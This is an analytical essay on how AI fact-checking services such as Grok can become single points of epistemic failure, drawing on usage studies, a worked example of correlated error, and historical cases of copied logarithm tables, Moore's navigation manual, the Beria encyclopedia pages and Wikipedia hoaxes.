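# Preventing AI-run verification services from becoming single points of epistemic failure

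## What an AI verification service is and how it becomes a single point of failure

A verification service takes a claim and judges whether it is true, usually giving reasons or sources. Newspapers and specialist websites have long done this by hand. Many people now ask an AI system instead. They may use a general chatbot such as ChatGPT, a search tool that answers in prose such as Perplexity, or Grok, the assistant that the company xAI runs inside the social network X. Anyone on X can reply to a post with "@grok is this true?" and get a public answer within minutes. In this section, a verdict is the service's judgement on one claim, and the operator is the company or body that runs the service and can change its model, instructions or sources.

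A single point of failure is a part whose fault makes the whole system fail because nothing else catches the error. A verification service becomes one when many people consult it and the other checks either disappear or rely on the same sources as the service. Size alone is not enough. If newspapers catch its mistakes the same day, a service with a hundred million users can do less damage than a smaller one that nobody checks.

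### One claim on its way through a service

In September 2025 a CCTV video circulated on X with the claim that it showed an illegal Bangladeshi immigrant whom the camera had helped to catch. A user asked Grok for details. Grok replied that the footage showed a fatal road-rage attack in a suburb of Mumbai on 12 October 2024, and gave dates for when news reports first carried it. The Indian fact-checking site Alt News found that every detail in the answer was wrong. Several steps could have produced the error, and a reader of the answer cannot tell which one did.

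Verification begins with a user's question, which can be ambiguous. Someone who asks "Is this true?" under a video may be asking about the arrest, the man's nationality, or whether the footage is genuine. In *Fact-check?*, Wack and Warren (2026) studied such questions to Grok from January and February 2026. In 89.8% of those answered, the dispute was over the facts stated in a post, and in about 5% it was over the authenticity of an image or video.

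The service then searches for evidence. In *ShareChat* (2025), a dataset of chatbot conversations, about 57% of 14,415 Grok conversations included sources, citing X 40,624 times and Wikipedia 12,507 times. Grok may therefore check a claim that spread on X against other posts on X. The search also draws on the work of human fact-checkers. ASL19's *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* (2026) describes accurate Grok replies that cited Factnameh, a Persian-language fact-checking outlet, which published 92 fact-checks and investigations between 28 February and 8 April 2026. When nobody has investigated a claim, the search can still return something that resembles the question, such as an old crime report for a new video.

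Next, a language model produces a judgement from the retrieved text and what it learned in training. Marchal, Chan and colleagues at Google DeepMind and Google Research acknowledge in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026) that how models weigh conflicting sources is still largely opaque. The operator steers the model with standing instructions called the system prompt. *Don't Change My View* (2025), a paper on auditing models for ideological bias, reproduces xAI's system prompt for Grok 4. The prompt instructs the model to look for sources that represent "all parties/stakeholders" on controversial questions, and not to mention the instructions unless the user asks. An operator can change the answers every user gets by editing one line of the system prompt.

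The service then gives a verdict. Of the 24,439 posts in Wack and Warren's data that Grok answered, it rated 40.0% true and 37.9% false, gave a mixed verdict on 20.0% and declined to give one on 2.1%. Only 30.4% of the answers named a source or gave a link. Another 59.8% referred to unnamed reports or searches, and the rest offered no evidence.

The last step is what the reader does with the answer. The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) reports that, in a survey across 27 countries, 4% of all respondents said they always or often click through from a chatbot to the original news source, against 19% from search engines. Only about 9% of respondents use chatbots for news, so somewhere above four in ten of those users say they click through. But most of the Grok answers in Wack and Warren's data contained no links.

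### Why people take anyone's word at all

Hardwig (1985) argued in *Epistemic Dependence* that people cannot check everything they believe for themselves, and that a person who tried would end up with worse beliefs. He noted that he believed smoking causes lung cancer, and countless other things, without holding the evidence for them. He could imagine gathering the evidence for any one of these beliefs but not for all of them, and for some, such as relativity, he doubted he had the talent.

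On Hardwig's account, B instead has good reasons to believe that A has good reasons to believe some proposition. B's reasons are that A has done the necessary inquiry, and they add nothing to the case for the proposition itself. Hardwig concluded that a chain of such appeals can be any length but has to end with someone who has the evidence. This condition matters a good deal for machines.

Hardwig went further and claimed that it is sometimes irrational to think for oneself, since a layperson's own inquiry is cruder than the expert's. Experts depend on one another in the same way. Hardwig's example was a particle physics paper with 99 authors, many of whom would not have known how a given number in it was produced. Almassi (2007), in *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence*, disputed the idea that the layperson has no evidence, but concluded that one can reject it and still accept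 that laypeople depend on experts. This disagreement matters little for the user of a verification service, because on either view someone else did the work.

Hardwig allowed laypeople to refuse to defer to an expert who has a stake in the answer, lies, or covers for colleagues, and said they should suspend belief, if they can, when experts are divided. But laypeople are badly placed to notice bias or bad faith. Other experts notice it because they can test arguments that a layperson can only accept, and laypeople turn to them for a second opinion.

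Those protections work only if there are others to ask. When millions consult one service, the second opinion comes from the same source as the first. And if the service cites posts whose writers got their facts from it, following the citations never leads to anyone with evidence. *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) draws a similar contrast between institutions and models. In most institutions, an important judgement passes through several people, who can catch each other's mistakes. A model merges much of that judgement into a single set of weights, so a systematic flaw reaches every deployment at once unless something downstream stops it.

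### Twenty checkers or one

Replacing many checkers with one equally accurate checker does not change how many people are misled on average. Suppose twenty checkers each serve an equal share of the public and are each wrong on 5% of claims. Their errors are independent, so knowing that one checker has a claim wrong does not help predict whether another does. If people believe what they hear, these twenty checkers mislead an average of 5% of the public per claim, and so does a single checker that serves everybody and is wrong on 5% of claims.

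The errors fall very differently. The single checker misleads nobody on 95 claims out of 100 and everybody on the other five. For the twenty to mislead most of the public, at least eleven have to be wrong about the same claim, and the chance of that is

Σ (k = 11 to 20) C(20, k) × 0.05^k × 0.95^(20−k) ≈ 5.4 × 10⁻¹⁰,

or about one in two billion. The price is that small errors become common. At least one of the twenty is wrong on 64% of claims (1 − 0.95²⁰), although together they mislead a quarter of the public or more on only about one claim in 400. Scattered errors also tend to give themselves away, since two neighbours with opposite verdicts have a reason to look further. When a sole checker is wrong, the neighbours agree.

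All of this hangs on independence. Errors are correlated when checkers are wrong on the same claims more often than chance would produce. Suppose that on one claim in a hundred all twenty checkers rely on the same false source, while each keeps its overall error rate of 5%. The chance of misleading most of the public is then at least one in a hundred, nearly twenty million times what it was, and adding more checkers of the same kind would not bring it down. (The mathematics of panels belongs with the discussion of using several models as a check.)

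There is evidence that AI systems are correlated in this way. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that a fault in one widely used model can spread to every application built on it, and that separately developed models may share vulnerabilities. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which come from three different companies, on 568 forecasting questions with known outcomes. Their errors correlated at 0.77 on average, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one; Spiro gives 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for human forecasters. Part of that correlation comes from defining an error as the forecast minus the outcome. Under this definition, two forecasters who answer "50%" to every question have perfectly correlated errors, even on events that nobody could have foreseen. The models are also old, and forecasting is a different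 task from checking a claim about the past. The result is a reason not to count three chatbots as three independent opinions, but I would not apply the 0.77 figure to fact-checking.

### Drift, manipulation and correlated error

A verification service can fail in three ways, each needing a different remedy. The invented claim that a certain herbal extract shortens colds can illustrate how they differ.

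Suppose the service rates a claim "unsupported" in March and "mostly true" in May, after the operator has installed a new model, although no new trial has been published in between. This is drift, a change in how the service judges the same kind of claim without new evidence to justify it. If a sound trial supporting the claim had come out in April, the change would have been a correction.

Manipulation is a deliberate attempt to change verdicts for reasons other than the truth. The extract's maker might fill the web with pages that imitate medical reviews, which the search step picks up. Or the service's owner, who holds shares in the maker, might add a line favoring the extract to the system prompt.

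Correlated error is the tendency of two or more checkers to be wrong on the same claims more often than chance would produce. It can occur without any change to the service and without anyone being at fault. Here the service has called the claim "mostly true" since its first day because its search found a flawed review. Rival services found the same review, so a careful user who consults three of them gets the same verdict from each. The review is the common cause, a single fault that makes several checkers wrong together.

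Comparing a service's verdicts with its past ones will expose drift, but it will never expose the error caused by the flawed review, because that verdict did not change. Catching that error requires a checker that uses different evidence. From outside, manipulation can look like drift, as with the owner's new position, or like correlated error, as with the planted pages. Unlike drift and correlated error, manipulation has someone behind it who will adapt to the operator's defences.

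It can be hard to tell how many independent checks a claim has had. In autumn 2025, a false claim spread that protest footage shown on the American channel MSNBC dated from 2017. That's Nonsense's *Grok inspired Misinformation reveals a premature dependence on “fact Checking AI”* links the claim to Grok. X also has a separate system, Community Notes, in which volunteers write corrections that appear under a post once raters who usually disagree find them helpful. The Columbia Journalism Review reported that a note on the footage was also wrong, since the video came from that October's No Kings protest. If the note's author relied on Grok, the note was not an independent check.

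### How far people rely on these services

Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026), in *Asking Grok*, collected a random sample of 169,137 posts that invoked Grok on X, with Grok's replies, between 7 March and 28 May 2025. Requests to verify something made up 17.8% of the posts. Use was wide and apparently shallow. Most users (76.8%) asked once, 1.46% asked five times or more, and the most active 1% accounted for 8.56% of the activity. The median reply had 44 impressions and no likes. Bobek and colleagues caution that data from the weeks after a launch may reflect experimentation more than habit.

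The 76.8% is better read as an upper limit on one-time use, because someone who asked Grok ten times could easily appear only once in a sample of 169,137. In *@Grok Is This True?*, Renault, Mosleh and Rand counted 1.67 million fact-checking requests to Grok and Perplexity between February and September 2025. These made up 7.6% of all interactions with the two bots, which implies some 22 million interactions. Small audiences are also only partly reassuring, because a thousand people who ask about the same rumour and get the same wrong answer are together a large audience.

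Newer figures suggest the habit has persisted. Wack and Warren sampled one in ten replies with phrases such as "is this true" and found 47,899 queries in January and February 2026, which implies a total of roughly 8,000 a day. The Irish broadcaster RTÉ reported that mentions of Grok rose to 1.8 million when war began in the Middle East on 28 February, from a daily average of 1.27 million. A few days later, X's owner, Elon Musk, urged users to fact-check any post with Grok.

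Outside X, use is more concentrated and less visible. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults, found that 44% use ChatGPT, about a quarter use Gemini, and at most about one in ten use Grok. Six in ten read the AI summaries above search results. When Verasight asked 1,000 US adults about using chatbots for politics (*Views on AI in elections*, 2026), 24% said they use them to fact-check something they saw or heard, and 56% said they never use them for politics.

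Chatbots are still a minor source of news. The Reuters Institute reports that 10% of people worldwide use them for news each week, up from 7% a year earlier, and 1% call AI their main source. It found no growth in the United States, Britain, France or Germany. A third of those who use chatbots for news ask them to assess whether a source is reliable. Among users, 44% trust chatbots for news, compared with 17% of everyone else.

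No AI service is yet the public's only checker, but on particular claims one may already be the only check available. Of the 29,294 questioned posts in Wack and Warren's final sample, 84.4% had received no Community Note and 3.3% displayed one, or about thirty Grok answers for every post with a visible note. Bobek and colleagues found that when a note did eventually appear, a user had invoked Grok first in 85.7% of cases. X's rules widen the gap because Community Notes never displays a note that confirms a post, whereas Grok rated as true 51.4% of the posts on which it gave a true or false verdict. A reader who doubts an accurate post will therefore very often have no check on X other than Grok.

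### What would justify trust in such a system

Marchal and colleagues take Hardwig's dependence as given and ask what could justify extending it to AI systems. At the level of society, they worry about what they call epistemic homogenization. If most people rely on systems that developers trained on overlapping data and optimised for similar goals, the systems may come to behave alike, and people may come to gather information, frame problems and weigh evidence in similar ways. The public can correct a shared wrong verdict once someone produces better evidence, but that is harder if everyone has learned to overlook that kind of evidence.

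They set three conditions for trusting a system as a source of knowledge. First, it must show competence, which includes passing tests on a fixed list of questions, keeping up as facts change, and judging how reliable its sources are. Second, it must be falsifiable, so its claims should come with an audit trail, the weight it gave to conflicting evidence, and a statement of what would overturn the conclusion. Third, it must behave as an honest and intellectually humble person would, regardless of how it works internally.

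The second condition is the most useful to someone judging a service, but it is also the hardest to meet. Current practice is far from it, as Grok named a source in only three answers out of ten. Marchal and colleagues concede that the reasoning a model writes out may be a plausible story produced after it has reached its answer, and that readers sometimes trust an answer more just because it comes with an explanation.

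Their paper is a normative proposal and tests none of this. Meeting all three conditions would not be enough either, because the lone checker in the arithmetic above could be competent, open to challenge and honest about its uncertainty, and still mislead everyone on 5% of claims. Marchal and colleagues accept that properties of the model are not enough, and they call for institutional support around it: records of where information came from, public logs of significant model updates, support for journalists and librarians, and protected collections of human-vetted knowledge for checking AI systems.

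### The case for one excellent service

The twenty-checkers example assumed the same error rate for both arrangements, and a defender of a single service should dispute that assumption. Suppose the single service is wrong on 1% of claims and each of the twenty is wrong on 5%. The single service then misleads a fifth as many people on average. The twenty are still the better choice only if an error that reaches everyone at once does more than five times as much harm per person misled as errors scattered among the public. That is implausible for a claim about a phone's battery life, but quite plausible for a false report that the tap water is unsafe or that polling stations have closed early, because the harm comes from everyone acting on the report at the same time.

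Hardwig's argument also supports the case for a single service. If one source is better informed than the rest, deferring to a worse one for the sake of variety looks irrational for an individual. A single service can also pool the money for testing, and a correction made once reaches every later user. Marchal and colleagues see a role for AI as an "epistemic backstop" that flags deception as it happens. The realistic alternative is often no check at all. The newsletter Indicator advises against trusting Grok on fast-moving news or images of conflict, but reads the research as suggesting that its assessments may be "more right than wrong at scale".

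Spiro's data offer mixed evidence. The pooled forecasts of people on Metaculus, a forecasting site, had a Brier score (the average squared gap between forecast and outcome, so lower is better) of 0.084, against 0.161 for the best of the three models. These were practised forecasters, though, and models have since improved. Spiro also tested whether the models' biases had spread to the human forecasts after ChatGPT's launch and found no significant effect. The test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated, so the result is weak evidence against the assumption that people simply absorb whatever a chatbot tells them.

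The defender's case depends on the service's error rate actually being 1% and staying there. Someone has to measure that rate, and an operator can raise it with one bad update or one edited instruction. If it rises to 6%, the service misleads more people than the twenty mediocre checkers would have. By then the twenty may have closed for lack of users, and people would go on using the service because of trust lock-in, in which a widely trusted tool keeps its position whether or not it still deserves it.

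## How earlier reference works failed their readers

Readers of printed reference works were once in much the same position as users of a verification service. A ship's officer in 1795 had no time to recompute his navigation tables, and the owner of a state encyclopedia could not visit the archives it drew on. Credit rating agencies and the companies that issue security certificates to websites have also failed a public that trusted them, but old copies of reference works survive, so anyone can compare them to see what went wrong.

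### Twenty logarithm tables with the same six mistakes

Before calculators, surveyors, astronomers and navigators used printed tables of logarithms to multiply long numbers. They looked up the logarithm of each number (the power of ten that gives it), added the logarithms, and looked up which number had that sum as its logarithm. In 1624 Henry Briggs published logarithms for the numbers up to 20,000 and from 90,000 to 100,000. Four years later the Dutch publisher Adriaan Vlacq published a table to ten decimal places that filled the gap. *Charles Babbage's Table of Logarithms (1827)* (Campbell-Kelly, 1987) reports that for nearly 300 years every published table derived, directly or indirectly, from these two. Computing a new table took so much labour that later table-makers corrected and shortened the old ones instead.

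In the 1820s the army officers surveying Ireland needed a few hundred accurate sets of logarithm tables, and the mathematician Charles Babbage prepared a new table for them. Comparing existing tables for the project revealed six errors shared by several apparently independent works. The science lecturer Dionysius Lardner reported in *The calculating engine* (1834) that all six errors appeared in thirteen sets of tables published in London between 1633 and 1822, as well as in two sets from Paris and one each from Gouda, Avignon, Berlin and Florence. Only Georg Vega's tables and the more recent printings of François Callet's were free of them.

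The Royal Society also owned a set printed in Chinese characters, with no source credited, and Babbage found the same six errors there. A reader who doubted one of these figures could have checked it in twenty works from three centuries and two continents and found the same figure in all of them.

*Introduction to Chinese and Japanese tables of logarithms* (Roegel, 2012) lists two errors in Vlacq's logarithms. Those of 57628 and 57629 end in 35875 and 10436 but should end in 35475 and 10836, so an 8 and the 4 directly below it have been swapped. Lardner's explanation was that the two pieces of type came loose during printing and the pressmen put each back in the other's place. Someone calculating the logarithms would be unlikely to make that mistake, so finding it in a later table is strong evidence of copying.

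The mistake even affected tables that left out the wrong digits. Many later tables gave only seven decimal places, but their makers rounded before dropping the last three figures. The wrong 8 raised the seventh place from 5 to 6 in one logarithm, and the wrong 4 kept it at 0 instead of 1 in the next. Lardner counted sixteen seven-place tables with these rounding errors.

Babbage concluded that the Chinese tables came from Vlacq's. Roegel points out that Babbage may have already known this, since Vega had reported in 1794 that printers in Peking reissued Vlacq's works in 1721. That makes the discovery less impressive, but Vega's separate report supports the method of tracing tables by their shared errors, because both lead to the same source.

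When one table is copied from another, how much their agreement counts depends on how much checking the copyist did, and a reader cannot tell that from the printed table. If he copied every figure blindly, the tables match whether the original is right or wrong, so a match is no evidence that a figure is right. If he caught and corrected half of the errors he met, a right figure was twice as likely as a wrong one to come through unchanged, so a match doubles the odds that the figure is right. That is still far weaker evidence than a fresh calculation would provide.

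Babbage did not recompute the logarithms for his own table either. According to Campbell-Kelly, he had a printer typeset Callet's 1795 table again, and his helpers read the proofs nine times against the tables of six predecessors. The result was one of the most accurate tables printed up to that time, but it still contained one of Vlacq's misprints.

In 1872 the Scottish mathematician Edward Sang offered a free copy of his new table to anyone who found an error in it. A Dr Whitcom of Milwaukee reported that the logarithm of 52943 was wrong in the last place. In a letter printed as *Mr. Sang's Seven Figure Logarithms*, Sang traced the error to Vlacq, who had 85868 for 85468. It had lasted 244 years and passed into Taylor's table of 1792, Callet's of 1795, Hutton's of 1804 and the 1841 printing of Babbage's, among others. Four of Babbage's nine proofreads had used those same editions of Taylor,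 Callet and Hutton, so they checked this entry against copies of the same error. Sang settled the matter without consulting any rival table. Since 52943 is 11 times 4813, he added the logarithms of those two numbers from his own manuscript, which ran to 28 places.

Errors in reference works stayed in circulation even after they were found. The *Opus Palatinum*, a large collection of trigonometric tables from 1596, had a fault that ran through its first 86 pages. Bartholomaeus Pitiscus recomputed those pages and published the correction in 1607, but most copies had already gone out, and few owners ever replaced the faulty part. A later compiler, Schulze, worked from the Berlin Academy library's copy, which was uncorrected, and reprinted the whole fault.

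Lardner, however, was arguing for Babbage's planned calculating machine. Swade, in *Automatic Computation*, shows that Lardner's essay grew out of popular lectures that covered the scandal of faulty tables instead of the mathematics, which the hosts thought too hard for their audiences. Lardner's figure of more than 3,700 errors in forty tables counts mistakes that the publishers had already acknowledged in lists of corrections, so it measures detection as much as failure. Swade fairly objects that Lardner ignored how decades of use gradually removed errors from the tables. But the six errors survived nearly two centuries of use, perhaps because a mistake in the eighth decimal place rarely hurt anybody.

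### Separate calculators who agreed on a wrong answer

The obvious remedy for copying is to have two people do the calculation separately. Lardner called this the surest check on computational errors, especially if they use different methods, but he also collected cases where it failed.

The Astronomical Society had two people compute its star catalogue independently, and W. S. Stratford, who ran the *Nautical Almanac*, compared and examined the results. Both people got the same wrong position for one star, χ Cephei, down to the last digit, and Stratford missed the error. The astronomer Francis Baily noticed something odd and recomputed the position, but he got the same wrong number. He noticed only by accident, while going over his work a second time, that he had made the same slip as they had.

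Gaspard de Prony had similar trouble with the great French tables of the 1790s, for which he employed nearly a hundred human computers. On many occasions, three or more of them working separately returned the same wrong result. Some calculations contain a step where people tend to make the same mistake, and additional people following the same procedure tend to make it too. These are anecdotes, and Lardner gives no rate, so we cannot tell from them how often double computation failed.

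A version of the same problem is easier to measure in physics. In *Assessing Uncertainty in Physical Constants* (1986), Max Henrion and Baruch Fischhoff examined historical measurements and recommended values of quantities such as the speed of light. Each value was published with a stated uncertainty, which later and better measurements showed to be consistently too small. In 1941, for example, the physicist Raymond Birge reviewed the evidence and recommended a speed of light of 299,776 kilometres per second, give or take 4. The accepted value is now 299,792.458, which differs from his by about four times the stated error. Several experiments from the preceding years had clustered around the low figure. New techniques, including Louis Essen's work with microwaves in the late 1940s, produced the higher one.

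One explanation for the cluster is herding. Experimenters look hard for mistakes when their result differs from the accepted value and stop looking when it agrees, so each new measurement leans towards the old ones. Another is that everyone overlooked the same flaw in similar equipment, which would produce the same cluster even if nobody deferred to earlier results. Overly narrow error bars are consistent with both explanations. Either way, a reader who took the cluster as confirmation, or who trusted the experimenters' own estimates of their uncertainty, would have been too confident.

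### Moore's manual and Bowditch's recomputation

John Hamilton Moore's *Practical Navigator* first appeared in 1772 and became the most popular navigation manual in English. Richard Hubbard, an editor of the manual's modern successor, writes in *Ocean Navigator* that it appealed to captains because they had needed two books to find their longitude, and Moore put the tables and the instructions into one. Moore also copied the mistakes in his sources and added some of his own.

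People knew that Moore's navigation manual contained errors. *A New Look at Nathaniel Bowditch, Nineteenth-Century America's Numbers Man* (Thornton, 2017) quotes Thomas Jefferson complaining in 1791 that "the later edns. are so incorrect as to be worth nothing." Yet Moore's was still the leading text when Nathaniel Bowditch, a self-taught mathematician from Salem, Massachusetts, first went to sea in 1795. This is a simple case of trust lock-in. A navigator needed some book, his teachers had used this one, and he could not tell from a general warning about errors which figures to avoid.

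Bowditch began noticing errors on that first voyage and recomputed the tables he used most. Edmund Blunt, an American printer, heard about this and hired him to help correct an edition, which came out in 1799. A second followed in 1800, and by the next Bowditch had changed so much that Blunt published it under Bowditch's name, as *The New American Practical Navigator* (1802). The usual count of errors in Moore's tables is 8,000, but the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency's *Nathaniel Bowditch, Pioneer in Quest for Navigation Accuracy* puts it at over 11,000. Neither figure comes with a list of the errors that readers could use to check it.

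Most of the errors were in the fifth and sixth places of logarithms and had little practical significance, according to the biographical note in the *American Practical Navigator* (2024), Bowditch's book, which the same agency now publishes. But Moore also treated 1800 as a leap year, which it was not, because century years are leap years only if they are divisible by 400. His table of the sun's declination (its angle north or south of the equator) was therefore a day out from March onwards. For 1 March he gave 7°11′ instead of 7°33′. Navigators found their latitude by combining the declination with the height of the sun at noon, and one minute of latitude is one nautical mile, so even a careful officer with a good instrument could place his ship 22 nautical miles from its true position.

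In his 1802 preface, Bowditch called this "very criminal inattention" and blamed it for the loss of two vessels north of Turk's Island in the Caribbean. He was selling a competing book at the time, and later accounts seem to rely on his claim. But anyone can check the arithmetic, and an error of 22 miles near a reef is obviously dangerous. The case also shows why the number of errors is a poor guide to harm, since one wrong assumption about the calendar spoiled a whole table while thousands of wrong digits did little damage.

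The manual was fixed because someone outside it recomputed its figures and a publisher had a commercial reason to print the results. Bowditch was also fairly open about remaining faults. The catalogue entry for the first edition of *The new American practical navigator* records a page of errata and two more pages listing errors in Hutton's logarithm tables.

Bowditch's own book soon had the same problem. In 1804 the Scottish author Andrew Mackay, who was selling a rival manual, wrote that Bowditch's tables were full of errors. Thornton concludes in *Sea History* (2017) that Mackay was right about the copy he had seen. The American edition was sound, but Blunt had sold the rights to a London edition, and either the publisher or the printer there had introduced mistakes. London readers who bought the book because of the American edition's reputation therefore got faulty figures.

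### The replacement pages for Lavrentiy Beria

Editors changed the *Great Soviet Encyclopedia* on purpose, whereas the errors in Moore's case were unintended. Volume 5 of the second edition, published in 1950, included an admiring article about Lavrentiy Beria, the long-serving head of the Soviet security apparatus, with a full-page portrait. After Stalin's death, Beria's rivals arrested him in June 1953 and had him shot that December.

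Early in 1954, the state publisher of the Great Soviet Encyclopedia sent subscribers replacement pages that omitted the article on Lavrentiy Beria. It recommended that they cut out pages 21 to 24 and his portrait with scissors or a razor blade, then paste in the new pages. These filled the space with longer entries on neighbouring subjects in the alphabet, including the Bering Sea and an eighteenth-century courtier named Bergholz.

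The replacement removed the evidence that the encyclopedia had recently praised him, although the first version had been propaganda rather than a truthful account. The publisher had to announce the change because it needed every subscriber's help to make it. Libraries abroad received the same envelope, and some kept both versions. The publisher never issued an ordinary correction, but later readers could use those uncut copies to see exactly what the editors had withdrawn and when.

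### The capture of Croatian Wikipedia

Wikipedia has no chief editor who could issue such an order. Each language edition governs itself, and its volunteers elect administrators who can delete pages, lock them against changes and block other users. The Croatian edition shows how a few people can take over such a system from within.

In June 2021, the Wikimedia Foundation, which hosts Wikipedia, published an outside expert's assessment of the Croatian-language edition. The expert found that a group of like-minded administrators and editors had held effective control for about a decade and had slanted articles towards a radical nationalist view of history. For example, articles played down the crimes of the Ustasha, the fascist movement that ruled Croatia during the Second World War, and the nature of its concentration camp at Jasenovac. The group undid changes by editors who objected and blocked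 their accounts. Blocking opponents also protected the administrators from removal, because the people who remained were the ones who voted.

Croatian newspapers reported on the problems at Croatian Wikipedia in 2013, and the education minister, Željko Jovanović, advised pupils not to rely on it. The group of administrators who ran it stayed in place for another seven years. In late 2020 the wider Wikimedia community, whose members the local group could not block, banned one leading administrator from all its projects, and several others lost their powers soon after.

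Zarine Kharazian, Kate Starbird and Benjamin Mako Hill, in *Governance Capture in a Self-Governing Community* (2024), asked why the Croatian Wikipedia was captured while the Serbian edition, similar in size and age and under similar pressures, largely was not. From interviews with members of both communities, they proposed three causes: the Croatian edition was an attractive target, it was slow to open positions of authority to newcomers, and it relied more on personal ties than on formal rules. Their explanation is plausible but remains a hypothesis, because it rests on two cases and on interviews conducted after the event. Open editing alone does not explain the capture, because both editions had it.

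### Planted facts and circular sources

A single anonymous edit can also do damage. In May 2005 someone created a Wikipedia biography of John Seigenthaler, a retired American newspaper editor who had once worked for Robert Kennedy. It falsely claimed that he had briefly been suspected of involvement in the assassinations of both John and Robert Kennedy. A friend of Seigenthaler's found the text in September, and Wikipedia's administrators removed it in October, after 132 days. Answers.com and Reference.com had automatically copied the article and kept it for some weeks longer, so a reader who checked the claim there could have mistaken the copies for independent confirmation.

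Seigenthaler described the affair in *USA Today* that November. Daniel Brandt, a critic of Wikipedia, then traced the network address behind the edit to a delivery company in Nashville, where an employee admitted that he had written the text as a joke. Wikipedia responded by requiring people to register before creating articles in English. The rule would not have prevented the hoax, since registration takes a minute. The hoax lasted four months because nobody who knew anything about Seigenthaler had read the page in that time.

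False claims last longer once a respectable source repeats them. In February 2009, just before Karl-Theodor zu Guttenberg became Germany's economics minister, an anonymous user added a false forename, "Wilhelm", to his German Wikipedia article. Several news outlets, including *Bild* and *Spiegel Online*, printed the name. When Wikipedia's editors asked for evidence, someone cited the *Spiegel Online* article, which had taken the name from Wikipedia. The hoaxer soon explained the hoax on a media blog, and the name was removed.

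Another joke lasted about six years on Wikipedia. In 2008 an American student, Dylan Breves, added to the article on the coati, a relative of the raccoon, that it is also called the "Brazilian aardvark". British newspapers repeated the name, and Wikipedia's editors later cited a newspaper as the source for it. *The New Yorker* told the story in 2014. By then some people really did use the name, so the claim had become partly true.

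Copies of the logarithm tables at least all traced back to a first edition. In the two hoaxes, the citations were circular, because Wikipedia cited sources that had taken the statement from Wikipedia. Wikipedia's rule that facts need a published source works only if the source has its own grounds, and readers can't tell from a footnote whether it does. The dates exposed the problem in both cases, since the statement was in Wikipedia before it was in any of the sources cited for it. Checking this requires a dated record of every edit.

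### *Nature*'s comparison of Wikipedia and Britannica

Two weeks after Seigenthaler's article, *Nature* published a result much more favourable to Wikipedia. Its reporters had chosen entries on scientific subjects from Wikipedia and the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* and sent each pair to an expert in the field, without saying which encyclopedia each entry came from. In the 42 usable reviews they received, the experts found four serious errors in each encyclopedia, such as misunderstandings of important concepts. They also counted 162 factual errors, omissions or misleading statements in Wikipedia and 123 in Britannica, an average of about four per Wikipedia article and three per Britannica article.

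Britannica replied in March 2006 with a long rebuttal, *Fatally Flawed*, and asked for a retraction. It objected that *Nature* had sent some reviewers only extracts, which they then criticized for omissions, and had at least once joined passages from separate articles. Some of the texts came from Britannica's yearbook or its encyclopedia for students. *Nature* had also accepted the reviewers' criticisms without checking them, and Britannica argued that many were mistaken. It also complained that the headline finding of similar accuracy did not fit a count in which Wikipedia had about a third more errors.

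*Nature* refused to retract. It replied that the reviewers did not know which encyclopedia they were reading, so any carelessness should have affected both equally. It also said it had put together extracts from both sources to make the entries comparable.

The reply deals well with the unchecked reviews and less well with the extracts. Blind review removes a reviewer's prejudice, but it cannot make up for an editor shortening the text beforehand, unless the shortening hurt both encyclopedias equally. The total also counts omissions and mistakes together, though they are not equally bad. Even if Britannica was right on many individual points, the study is reasonable evidence that Wikipedia's scientific articles were roughly comparable in quality to Britannica's, when many people had expected a far wider gap.

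A comparison of forty-two science entries does not show how reliable Wikipedia is in general. It does not cover biographies of retired editors or the history of Croatia, where people had reasons to distort the text or nobody was reading it. Wikipedia could be nearly as good as Britannica on the average scientific article and still host the Seigenthaler hoax in the same year. Testing an AI service on a sample of well-covered questions has the same limits.

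### How close the likeness to an AI service is

Chatbots that search the same web pages resemble the table-makers who copied Vlacq, and a user who asks three of them may be doing what Babbage's proof readers did at 52943. A shared source is harder to detect in chatbots, because they reword what they find, whereas the table-makers copied digit by digit, misprints included. An investigator can still look for odd details that several answers share, such as the same wrong date, but few will be as distinctive as two transposed figures.

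Moore's manual resembles a popular AI assistant that people tolerate despite knowing, in general terms, that it has faults. But checking the manual was a smaller task. Its tables had a fixed number of entries, all calculated from known formulas, so one determined man could redo them between voyages. A verification service accepts any claim, and no formula can settle most of them, so its auditors can only check a sample.

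The Beria pages are the nearest precedent for an operator who changes verdicts to suit someone in power. The most important difference is that the Soviet publisher had to write to every subscriber and rely on them to cut out the old pages, whereas an AI operator can edit a system prompt without telling anyone. Wikipedia falls between the two. Its text changes all the time, but it keeps a public history of each page. Brandt needed that history to trace the Seigenthaler edit, and outsiders needed it to document what the Croatian administrators did. Commercial AI services generally offer no equivalent. Even a saved answer is weak evidence that the operator changed something, because the same model can word its reply differently, or reach another verdict, when asked the same question twice.

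Corrections do reach readers more reliably through a live service than in print, where Pitiscus's new pages never reached the copy in Berlin. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency now continuously maintains the online edition of Bowditch's manual and describes a printed edition as a static picture in time. This is an improvement for a navigator who wants the latest figures, but one who suspects that a figure has changed will need an old copy to compare it with.

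## Finding the parts of a service on which everything depends

Babbage learned that twenty tables had a common source only because the same six errors appeared in all of them. People who build, buy or audit a verification service can find such a source before it misleads anybody by mapping what the service depends on. They list every part a verdict passes through and ask what happens if that part is wrong, missing or hostile. They then mark the parts that supposedly separate checkers share, and rank all the parts by how many verdicts a fault would affect and how long it would go unnoticed.

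### Listing the parts

The list needs at least eight entries: the language model, the operator's instructions to it, the search index (the stored copy of the web a search engine consults), the source documents the search returns, fact-checks published by people, the computers that host the service, the channel through which updates arrive, and the operator. Published fact-checks are source documents too, but they need their own entry because AI services rely on them so heavily.

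Many of these parts belong to other companies. *Taxonomy of Risks on Automated Fact-Checking Systems Considering its Propagation* (Yajima, Oka and Okubo, 2026) diagrams how data flows through DEFAME, an open-source fact-checking system. DEFAME's language model chooses tools for each claim, such as a web search or a program that works out where a photograph was taken, and judges the claim from their results. The diagram puts the language model, the tools and the search engine outside the system's boundary because outside vendors generally supply them, so an audit of the developer's own code would miss all three.

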